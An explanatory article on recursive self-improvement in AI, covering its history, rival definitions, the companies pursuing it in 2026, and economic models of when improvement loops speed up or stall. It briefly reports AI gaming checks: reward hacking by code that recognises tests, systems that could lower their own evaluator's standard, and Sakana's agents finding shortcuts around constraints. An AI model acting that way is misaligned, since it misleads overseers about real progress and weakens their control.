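# Recursive self-improvement as a company goal, and what automating discovery would require

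## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements, over several rounds. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, mostly as a thought experiment. It had become a company goal by January 2026, when Richard Socher, the head of the chatbot company You.com, said he had started a company to pursue it. He explained that "AI is code, and AI can code," according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

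People use "recursive self-improvement" for three different claims: that AI helps build AI, that AI can run research by itself, and that each improvement makes the next one easier. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A programmer who lets a model write most of her code has shown that AI helps, but not that the model could have decided what to write or that the gains compound.

### From Good's argument to the seed AI

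Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism in which people build a machine good enough to design a better one, then have it do so. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists both passages among the early sources of the idea.

A widely quoted version came a few years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent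 machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Good's argument depends mostly on his definition. A machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines, which is hard to dispute. But the definition doesn't cover today's machines, which do some kinds of design work very well and others badly. Good also thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this assumes that the gain from one generation to the next does not shrink too fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as the central open problem and called it the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with a nuclear reactor, where physicists track *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one.

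While Good's machine starts out beyond human ability, the "seed AI" that Yudkowsky described in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) starts out weak. Its designers intend it to understand and modify itself, but at first the programmers do most of the improving. It can work only on small parts of itself, with clear measures of performance that the programmers supply. Much of the research on self-improvement in 2026 also involves small parts and clear measures, though Yudkowsky had a very different kind of program in mind from today's language models.

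Yudkowsky also distinguished there between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. He called human culture weakly self-improving because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that do the learning have stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains improve whatever is doing the improving.

An improvement is recursive only if it raises the capacity to make the next one. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, similarly distinguishes a succession of self-improvements from a growing ability to make them. Capacity can rise a little every round while the gains still dwindle, so the entry claims too much when it adds that a growing ability yields exponentially more improvement at each step.

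The test has borderline cases. Writing and printing made people better at research without changing anyone's brain, and better tools can do the same for a model without changing the model itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. The most useful answer is probably whatever produces the improvements, which usually means a model, the software around it, a supply of chips and some people. If one improvement makes it easier for that whole system to find the next, the process is recursive, regardless of how much the AI contributed.

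### The parts an AI could improve

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers need much more than weights to build and use a model, and AI can work on all of it.

AI developers begin by collecting and filtering enormous quantities of text, code and images. An AI can improve this data by removing bad documents, rewriting unclear ones or producing new examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely from Google DeepMind, count better training data as one form of recursive improvement. They think it is plausibly happening already through "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A better model writes better solutions, and the next model learns from them and writes better ones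 still. Learning from model output can also make models worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review work on "model collapse", in which successive models that learn from earlier models' output lose variety.

In pretraining, developers run the model over this data and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next piece of text better. This takes a lot of compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. An AI might propose a better network design or a better optimiser, the rule that sets how far each weight moves after each batch of data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of RSI, cites a 2016 case in which researchers used AI to find better optimisers. Improvements to pretraining are slow to take effect because developers have to train a new model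 to benefit from them.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes many attempts at a task, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of output more likely. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a version in which software can check the answers. AI can help by writing new tasks and their tests. If a test is bad, however, a model may learn to pass it without solving the problem, for instance by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the achievement it was meant to measure.

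The harness is the code around a trained model that manages its prompts, memory, tools, search and checking. A model that would otherwise answer one question and stop becomes an agent when a harness lets it take many steps and use tools towards a goal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that an agent can inspect and edit its own harness, and calls this the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself. Such an edit takes effect at once and requires few resources, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

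Each of these changes needs an evaluator to decide whether the result is an improvement. The evaluator can be a test, a score, a proof checker, an experiment or a person. Chen and colleagues rank automatic evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, the weakest. They find that self-improvement methods work better with evaluators higher in this ranking. An AI could improve evaluation by writing harder tests or detecting cheating. Handing evaluation over to an AI is awkward, though, because a system that can change its own evaluator can appear to improve by lowering the standard. Held-out tests, which use data or tasks that the system could not see or optimise against, give some protection.

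Finally, there are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the low-level programs that run on them. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have evolved faster algorithms for matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic operation in a language model, and improved circuits in production chips. Developers can start using a faster program within days, but a new chip design has to be manufactured first.

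### The research loop and who does each step

Researchers find improvements to all these parts through the same cycle of work. Take a team that wants to train models with less memory:

| Step | In the example | Who mostly does it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Can training use less memory? | People |
| Propose an idea | Store some of the numbers less precisely | People and AI |
| Implement it | Change the training code | AI, with people reviewing |
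| Test it | Train small models with and without the change | Agents, within limits that people set |
| Judge the result | Is the difference real, and does it matter? | Software where a score exists, otherwise people |
| Choose the next step | Scale up, adjust or give up | People |

This division of labour is rough and varies between laboratories. The best-known figure on implementation comes from Anthropic, which Chen and colleagues cite as stating that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing research directions remained the bottleneck. They use the company's account to frame their survey but not as evidence. That seems right, because Anthropic reported the figure itself, and the share of code Claude wrote doesn't measure its share of the research, since the lines that took the most thought may be a very small part of the code.

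Salvaggio describes a test that bears on the other steps. Researchers gave agents the questions behind human-written papers submitted to a major AI conference but not yet published, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising that an approach had failed.

Socher describes a shorter loop in a talk summarised by AI Engineer's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The system proposes an idea, implements it and tests it, and then the developers apply this loop to AI research itself. He does not list choosing the question or judging whether the answer matters as separate steps. This omission makes little difference for a task with a fixed score, because whoever wrote the score has already settled both.

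### Rival definitions

Socher, whose company Recursive launched in 2026 with $650 million, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) narrowly. According to NDTV, he holds that asking one AI to improve another is simply improvement. He says real RSI requires the whole pipeline of ideas, implementation and validation to run automatically, and the AI to develop an awareness of its own shortcomings. In a TechCrunch interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, he said that many people assume "auto-research" already counts as RSI, but that one can ask an AI to improve anything, including a letter. He thinks nobody has achieved RSI yet.

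He is right that automated research and recursion are different. His definition is also convenient for a newcomer, since it leaves the goal unclaimed by much larger rivals. But it requires full automation, which the test above does not. A loop with people at several points could speed up year after year, while a loop with no people in it could deliver the same modest gain every month. Full automation would matter a great deal for other reasons, including safety, but it does not show that improvements build on one another.

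*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, at the opposite extreme, defines RSI to include everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. The definition includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build a new successor, whether the gains grow explosively or die out. By this definition, RSI has been under way for years. Someone using Socher's definition could agree on all the facts about the same laboratories and still say that it has not begun.

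Chen and colleagues classify systems along two axes instead of asking whether or not each one is recursively self-improving. The first axis is what the system improves: its behaviour while in use, its weights through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. The second is how closed the improvement loop is, which depends on who validates changes. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, software produces the validation signal, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the other end, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

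Nearly all of the 1,250 papers use the middle arrangement, with automatic signals and human auditors. Chen and colleagues call this work bounded self-refinement, because the system improves against a fixed, outside evaluator. They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Their sample leans towards recent papers and can include company research only if the company chose to publish it.

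The grid helps locate a system, but it does not show whether the system passes the test of recursion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it classifies single improvements and does not track how one system develops over time. An agent that edits its own harness to score higher on a fixed benchmark counts as bounded but might still get better at editing harnesses, while a fully closed loop might learn nothing that helps with the next round.

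The words "weak" and "strong" are more confusing because writers use them differently. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, proposed three levels, which Zhang and colleagues restate. At the lowest, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. At the next level, weak RSI, a program improves its performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. At the highest, strong RSI, it improves its ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current systems at the weak level and find no deployed system that has convincingly gone beyond it.

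In the policy debate of late 2026, weak recursion means that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the rails for new lines. Strong recursion means that a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. This distinction depends on who directs the development, while Yampolskiy's depends on whether the improving mechanism itself gets better. Weak recursion in the policy sense can therefore still compound, and a good deal of economic growth has worked that way. AI that writes most of a laboratory's code under human direction is weak recursion, however fast the laboratory progresses.

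### A 20% speed-up

If a model rewrites a GPU program to run 20% faster, it has improved a piece of AI infrastructure, and the saving may be worth a lot of money. But the speedup alone isn't enough to make the improvement recursive.

First, the speed-up must be real. A rewritten program can run faster by skipping part of the calculation or storing the answers to the test inputs, so someone has to check it on inputs the model never saw. The improver must also depend on the program. A faster weather simulation doesn't make the model better at rewriting GPU programs.

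If the program takes up 30% of the running time of the training runs in which developers try out new ideas, making it 20% faster cuts its own running time by about 17% and shortens each whole run by 5%. The same chips can then carry out about 5% more experiments. This helps only if a shortage of compute was holding up the search. If results were already waiting for people to read them, the extra experiments only add to the backlog.

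A second speed-up also doesn't prove that the first one contributed to it, because the model may have been able to find both from the start. To find out whether the first one helped, developers would have to run the search twice on fresh problems, once with the faster program and once without it, using the same model and the same chips for the same length of time.

An optimising compiler translates human-written code into fast machine code. It can compile itself, which makes it run faster, but it still produces the same machine code as before, so compiling itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky did not count a compiler's improvements as self-improvements. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which records an exchange between him and the economist Robin Hanson, explains more generally that feeding a process back into itself achieves little when its output is flat or bounded.

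Now suppose the comparison shows that the extra experiments led to a further 1% saving that the developers would otherwise have missed. The 20% speed-up then passes the test, but it is far from causing an explosion. A 5% saving has produced a 1% saving, so *k* in the reactor analogy is 0.2. If that ratio holds, the successive savings shrink and add up to about 6.25%. A larger *k* would probably require the model to gain something besides speed. For example, developers might train it on its own successful rewrites, and it might then find the next speed-up in fewer attempts, without extra compute.

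## The companies that state it as their goal

In 2026 several companies said publicly that they wanted AI to improve itself, or that it had begun to. These statements are good evidence of what founders and managers intend and where they are investing, but much weaker evidence that the work is succeeding, because the people making them are usually raising money, hiring or selling something.

### Recursive

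Recursive, also called Recursive Superintelligence, has made RSI its entire business. It was about four months old when it launched on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). It had no product and fewer than 30 employees. Alphabet's venture capital arm, GV, co-led the round with the venture firm Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also took part. The round seems to have grown over the spring, since Pratty had earlier reported $500 million at a $4 billion valuation for the technology news site Sifted.

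Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, has seven co-founders. Two of them brought the idea at the centre of the company's plan, open-ended search, which never settles on a final goal. Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London, led the open-endedness and self-improvement teams at Google DeepMind, as Socher mentions in *AI that improves itself indefinitely*. Jeff Clune has long worked on evolutionary algorithms, which are computer searches modelled on natural selection. He also co-wrote the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. According to GV, four of Recursive's employees were among his co-authors.

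The others come mostly from large AI laboratories. Yuandong Tian was a research director at Meta, where he led work on an early Go-playing program, and Alexey Dosovitskiy co-wrote the 2020 paper on the Vision Transformer, which changed how researchers build image-recognition systems. Josh Tobin, the chief technology officer, was one of the first 25 people at OpenAI and later led its Deep Research project, according to Amplify Partners' *announcing our investment in recursive super intelligence*. The last two are Caiming Xiong and Tim Shi. This is a strong team, which makes Recursive more likely to produce good research, but that research may not lead to a self-improving system.

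Recursive plans to automate AI research first and the other sciences later. On its home page, the company promised that its "playbook" would soon let it revolutionise every scientific discipline, though it also said that many research and engineering challenges remained. GV describes the first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". (The Next Web has "50,000 doctors", probably the same phrase.) Neither source explains how anyone would measure this. Fifty thousand competent researchers who all have the same ideas, or who all wait for the same chips, may achieve little more than a few hundred would. The company hoped to publicly launch the next stage, a "Level 1" autonomous training system, in mid-2026.

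On 28 July, Recursive announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The announcement (Amazon, 2026) did not mention a Level 1 launch, but it reported Recursive's first public results, which were records on three benchmarks. The contract equals about 63% of what the company raised in May, which is a lot for a company of its size to commit to computing, even over several years. This suggests that Recursive expects to spend far more on experiments than on people.

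In the same announcement, Socher said that the system had already outperformed "years of human optimization" and added, "As our research loops run autonomously, that advantage will compound." The recursive part of the claim is the forecast that the advantage will compound. To support it, Recursive would need to show that its earlier discoveries made the later ones easier to find. Jason Bennett, who heads AWS's work with startups, also spoke of compounding, but he was talking about demand for compute, which AWS sells and which can grow every month without research getting any easier.

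### What the investors' texts are worth

GV wrote in the present tense that Recursive's system finds its own weaknesses, creates its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code to become more capable. But Recursive had not published any concrete technical results at launch, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, so GV's sentence is best read as a description of the design. The description still shows that Recursive wants to automate evaluation as well as the search for ideas.

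Texts like this are reliable about who invested, who works at the company and what the founders told investors. Investors may also have seen unpublished work, but readers can't check that. The backers also have their own interests. GV gains if the next investors value Recursive more highly, Amplify Partners had already backed Tobin's previous company, and Nvidia and AMD make the chips that such research uses. The Next Web took the chipmakers' involvement as a sign that they expect Recursive to become a customer soon.

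The investment doesn't show that the investors think success is likely. Suppose an investor gives Recursive a 5% chance of success and expects to lose everything otherwise. At a valuation of $4.65 billion, the investment would still break even on average if success made the company worth $93 billion, ignoring the years of waiting and dilution from new shares. Several AI companies were already worth much more than that in 2026.

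### How an open-ended search works

Recursive argues for open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new problems along with their solutions, whereas most optimisation has a fixed target, such as the lowest error on a test. It argues that biological and cultural evolution both built up an archive of "interestingly different discoveries", each of which made others possible, and that together they produced human intelligence. The company says AI research works the same way, except that human scientists have so far made the discoveries. It expects AI to take over this work, because learned methods have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning as compute and data have grown.

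A small working example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Clune and three colleagues presented in 2019 and which Amplify Partners single out among his earlier work. In POET, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross an obstacle course. The search starts with an easy, flat course and a controller, a small neural network that moves the robot's legs. It then repeats the following steps:

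1. It makes altered copies of the courses it already has, with wider gaps, say, or taller stumps.
2. It throws out the copies that are far too easy or too hard for the current controllers. From the rest it keeps those that differ most from earlier courses.
3. It gives each new course a controller of its own, copied from an existing one, and trains it there.
4. Now and then it tries controllers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the local controller, it takes over.

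The last step matters more than it might seem. On the flat course, one robot had learned to shuffle along half-kneeling, and this worked well enough that further training did not get it to stand up. A copy of its controller was moved to a course with stumps, which it could cross only by standing. When POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, it did better than the half-kneeling one. Few people would have thought of using stumps to teach walking on flat ground. Clune and his colleagues also tried training new controllers directly on some of the hardest courses POET had produced, and this failed. POET had solved those courses by first training controllers on others that a person might not have chosen.

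This makes the approach attractive for AI research. There, the courses might be new training tasks or research questions, and the controllers might be models, agents or training methods. A search that archives odd, half-successful ideas could return to them years later, as human researchers did with neural networks.

But POET had advantages that a research laboratory lacks. Its simulator could score an attempt quickly and with little computing power, while a serious test of a new way to train language models can take weeks and thousands of chips. POET could also measure how different two courses were by comparing a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps, but no comparable measure exists for whether two research ideas are *interestingly* different. And although POET kept inventing new courses, they could only vary so much because the researchers had supplied only a few kinds of obstacle.

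The argument from evolution has a similar gap. Recursive says that evolutionary processes "have no ceiling and keep innovating forever". Evolution does show that a process without a goal can produce intelligence, but it took billions of years and a whole planet, so it is weak evidence that a company can do the same with rented cloud computing. GV points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts and that aircraft fly much faster than birds. Both facts suggest that very capable machines are possible, but they don't favour open-ended search over other ways of building them.

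Recursive's first results don't test the bet either. The company set its records on benchmarks that other people wrote, with the goal and scoring method given in advance. An open-ended system may well do better on such tasks than an ordinary one, but to show that, someone would have to run both with the same model and compute.

Rocktäschel's other reason for automating science as a whole is what the Polish writer Stanisław Lem called an "information barrier", The Decoder reports. This is the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it or fit it together. Recursive hopes to get past the barrier by fully automating the scientific method. The problem is real, as anyone who tries to follow AI research knows, but it is at least as much a reason to automate reading as to automate experiments. A machine that ran thousands of experiments a day would give people even more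 results to keep up with, and they would then depend on the machine to identify which ones mattered.

### Sakana AI and the smaller firms

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026 to redesign "the AI development process itself with AI". Unlike Recursive, it already had a long list of published work. In 2024 it used a language model to invent DiscoPOP, a method for training models on people's preferences between answers. A later program, ShinkaEvolve, evolves computer code. Its results include a better way to spread work across the sub-networks of a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of them for each input. A Sakana agent also came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants. In March 2026, an article in *Nature* described The AI Scientist, Sakana's system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them.

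Sakana calls these projects its "lineage", but its list describes separate systems built by people and doesn't mention any of them building the next. Some, like DiscoPOP, improved a part of AI development, but others did not. In Digital Red Queen, for example, which Sakana ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, language models wrote programs that fought each other in the computer game Core War. It is a good example of open-ended search, since every strong program is a new opponent for other programs to beat, but winning at Core War doesn't make a language model better at writing the next program.

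The company's own roadmap is more careful. It has four phases: models built for use as agents, an AI Scientist that runs on them, RSI, and AI that countries with less compute can build for themselves. Agents would write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on only in the third phase, which means automating model design and at least some of the evaluation.

Sakana AI and Recursive share some research history, since Sakana developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with researchers at Clune's university, the University of British Columbia. They differ on compute. Recursive wants to run its loops "at massive scale", while Sakana wants the most "sample-efficient" engine, the one that needs to try the fewest candidates. Sakana notes that ShinkaEvolve solved some optimisation problems with only 150 samples. Needing so few would be a big advantage where each test is an expensive training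 run, but the sample count excludes the cost of training the language models that write the candidates. Sample efficiency also suits Sakana because it hopes to benefit from Japan's national AI strategy and can't outspend American laboratories.

Sakana's announcement says the company has seen self-modifications that pass benchmarks and then fail in use, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. This is the least flattering part of the announcement and the most believable, because a company has little reason to invent such problems.

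Two other young companies work on narrower parts of AI development. Ricursive Intelligence, which is unrelated to Recursive, works on chip design. Weco AI works on agents that improve the code of other agents.

### What the large laboratories say

The largest AI companies sell models and use them in their own research, but none exists mainly to pursue recursive self-improvement. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) found that some of them apply the term to any contribution from AI to improving a model, while others require the AI to do it all autonomously. Their announcements are therefore hard to compare.

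In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. It also announced that it had already built an automated "research intern", a system for well-defined tasks. Going from intern to researcher would presumably mean that the AI also defines the tasks, which is a harder skill than carrying them out. OpenAI has reported success at carrying out tasks. Its model GPT-5.5 found a way to divide up work that made text generation more than 20% faster, the company said, according to The Next Web.

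Anthropic uses a demanding definition of RSI, describing it as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" (quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, 2026). In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, it predicted that if the trend continued, AI systems might handle tasks that take a person weeks by 2027. But it has not said how close it is to full autonomy, according to an Associated Press article republished by Fortune. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, told the Associated Press that Anthropic's charts show AI getting closer to doing the research alone. He called this "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

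Before its planned share offering, Anthropic wrote in its amended S-1, the prospectus that American companies file with the financial regulator, that it "may imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes the passage. The statement deserves more weight than one made in an interview, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. However, companies also use these filings to list any conceivable development, and "may imminently" leaves open the possibility that nothing will happen. The statement could also attract investors as well as alarm safety researchers, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

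People inside the AI labs often expect RSI soon. Gladstone AI, which studies AI risks, interviewed researchers, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and most expected it to begin within 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more cautious in the spring. He gave a 30% chance that by 2027 an AI could train a more powerful successor without human involvement, and about 60% by the end of 2028. These forecasts need not conflict, because Clark's is about AI working without people, while the interviewees may have meant something weaker. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that anyone with a firm timetable struck him as "deluded or selling something". That seems too harsh on researchers who give probabilities and can see unpublished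 results, though they often own shares in the companies they describe.

Google's leaders speak as if the process has already begun. On 14 October 2026, in a discussion of the new model Gemini 4 Argon, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted by therandomarchivist in *2027*, with researchers and models working together on the next versions. This would not be RSI by Socher's definition, because people are still involved throughout. 凤凰网 reports that Brin is also using his influence to move resources towards RSI. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on RSI for Gemini, offered a more concrete sign. He said the cycle of models helping to build better models had sped up once the team that refines a model after its initial training started asking for more use of Argon instead of more chips. If that is typical, the team now expects to gain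 more from using the model than from having more chips, though this is an anecdote from the person in charge of the programme.

Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors, "I would expect the next twelve months to see continued acceleration because of RSI" (Search Engine Journal, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*). The word "continued" implies that RSI was already causing acceleration. Yet DeepMind's own safety report on Argon, published in the same week as Brin's remarks, had found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from start to finish, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

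The two statements may be about different things. On the call, Pichai praised Argon for helping Google's engineers produce more high-quality code, but engineers can write code much faster while research as a whole speeds up only a little. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, went further and told the *Financial Times* that RSI was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them in five weeks. But the number of releases is a poor measure of research speed, because a company can also release more models by training several sizes at once or by buying more chips. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs by itself, and he said that people would keep overseeing it.

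## When an improvement loop would speed up and when it would stall

Pichai's forecast of another year of acceleration depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than new advances become harder to make. Each advance usually takes more effort than the one before, a trend economists measured long before AI could do any research.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared the pace of progress in many fields with the research effort behind it. It found rising effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms, as Sunehag notes in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that steady progress has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

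If people did all the research on AI, the same diminishing returns would slow progress unless laboratories kept hiring. But a better model can do some of the next round of research, which a better tractor or chip cannot. Cunningham and colleagues report that, without counting this contribution from AI, studies of past progress in software and AI also found diminishing returns too strong for progress to sustain itself.

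Long-run averages may also mislead about the next few years. Sunehag describes progress as a series of S-shaped curves. Each new method develops slowly at first, improves quickly as its use expands, then yields smaller gains until another method takes over. AI research could be on the steep part of such a curve even if ideas get harder to find over the decades.

### A model with two outcomes

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI. One way to measure it is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less compute a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. A simple model of the loop is

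growth rate of *A* = *g* × *A*^*p*, where *p* = *b* − *d*.

The exponent *b* measures how much research input grows as AI improves, and *d* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When *A* doubles, research input is multiplied by 2^*b*, and the effort needed for the same percentage improvement is multiplied by 2^*d*. The constant *g* sets the pace and depends on things outside the loop, such as the number of researchers and chips.

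Suppose that each time *A* doubles, the next doubling takes twice as much effort, so *d* is 1. If the better AI multiplies research input by 1.62, *b* is 0.7 and *p* is −0.3. Progress slows because research input grows less than the effort required. If the better AI multiplies research input by 2.46, *b* is 1.3 and *p* is +0.3, and progress speeds up.

Solving the equation gives the time that *A* takes to double from any starting point: (1 − 2^−*p*) / (*p* × *g* × *A*^*p*). Starting from 2*A* instead of *A* multiplies this time by 2^−*p*. With *p* = −0.3, each doubling therefore takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and with *p* = +0.3 it takes 0.81 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the three cases soon look very different:

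| | *p* = −0.3 | *p* = 0 | *p* = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.23 years | 1 year | 0.81 years |
| Tenth doubling | 6.5 years | 1 year | 8 weeks |
| First ten doublings together | 30 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |
| All doublings together | No limit | No limit | 5.3 years |

The last cell is the mathematical singularity. Each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

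No real system could follow the curve to its end. The thirtieth doubling would have to take about 21 hours, far less than the time needed to train and test a large new model, and later ones would take seconds. The equation leaves out training runs, chip factories and electricity, so it sets no minimum time for a round of improvement. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before the singularity, though they say nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research. That point matters because ten doublings are already a thousandfold improvement, and the curve could be roughly right about the first four years even if it is wrong about the sixth.

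Estimating *p* from the historical record is hard. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, judged by the cost of matching the 2019 language model GPT-2, or one doubling about every nine months. But the laboratories were also adding staff and chips very quickly, which raises *g*. A negative *p* combined with a great deal of hiring could therefore produce the same steady pace.

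The model's weakest assumption is that *p* stays constant. It could rise as AI learns to do more kinds of research, or fall as the kinds it still can't do slow overall progress.

### The part that does not speed up

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula for such bottlenecks in the 1960s, when he was considering how much a computer gains from doing part of its work faster. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

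1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI can do 80 days of the work in a 100-day research project ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, 8 for that work and 20 for the rest. This is about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could make the project at most five times as fast. The other 20 days might be spent deciding what to study, waiting for experiments or judging whether a result matters.

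Amdahl's formula assumes that the project consists of the same tasks in the same proportions after the speed-up, but researchers can change the proportions. If writing code takes almost no time or effort, they might write detailed simulations to avoid some slow experiments, or try ten versions of an idea to spend less time arguing about which is best. The slow fraction can also shrink as models improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better technology helps. AI gets more research done per unit of compute, which raises *s* in Amdahl's formula, and the share of tasks that only people can do gets smaller, which raises *f*. Cutting that share from 20% to 10% raises the maximum speed-up from five times to ten, which no increase in *s* can do. The paper leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the hardest bottleneck to remove.

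Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the algorithms themselves. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that one comes to need almost no compute, the total falls by only half. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A GPU program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at, progress accelerates, and then the neglected parts use most of the compute. In the simple model, *p* would be positive for a while and then turn negative.

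### Whether AI labour can replace compute

Much of the theoretical dispute is about a "software-only" explosion, in which AI improves algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without new chips. More efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same hardware, so thinking and coding could become abundant, but the compute for experiments would stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model.

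People who expect an intelligence explosion argue that a large, skilled AI workforce would need fewer experiments, because it could choose tests more carefully and learn more from each one. It could also run most of them on small models. Sceptics reply that an idea for a large model eventually has to be tested on a large model, however carefully it has been thought through.

Economists describe this disagreement with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more labour if σ is above one, but if it is below one, compute eventually limits what any amount of labour can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies once an AI can fully replace a human researcher. The table applies their formula to a laboratory where labour and compute start out equally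 important and compute stays fixed. In the last column, λ measures how well research divides among many workers. It is 1 if no one duplicates another's work, and lower otherwise.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | *d* is below 0 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | λ/2 is greater than *d* |
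| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | λ is greater than *d* |

In the first row, extra labour soon adds almost nothing, so *b* falls towards zero. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. In the last row, *b* equals λ, and an explosion is possible if the extra workers speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it.

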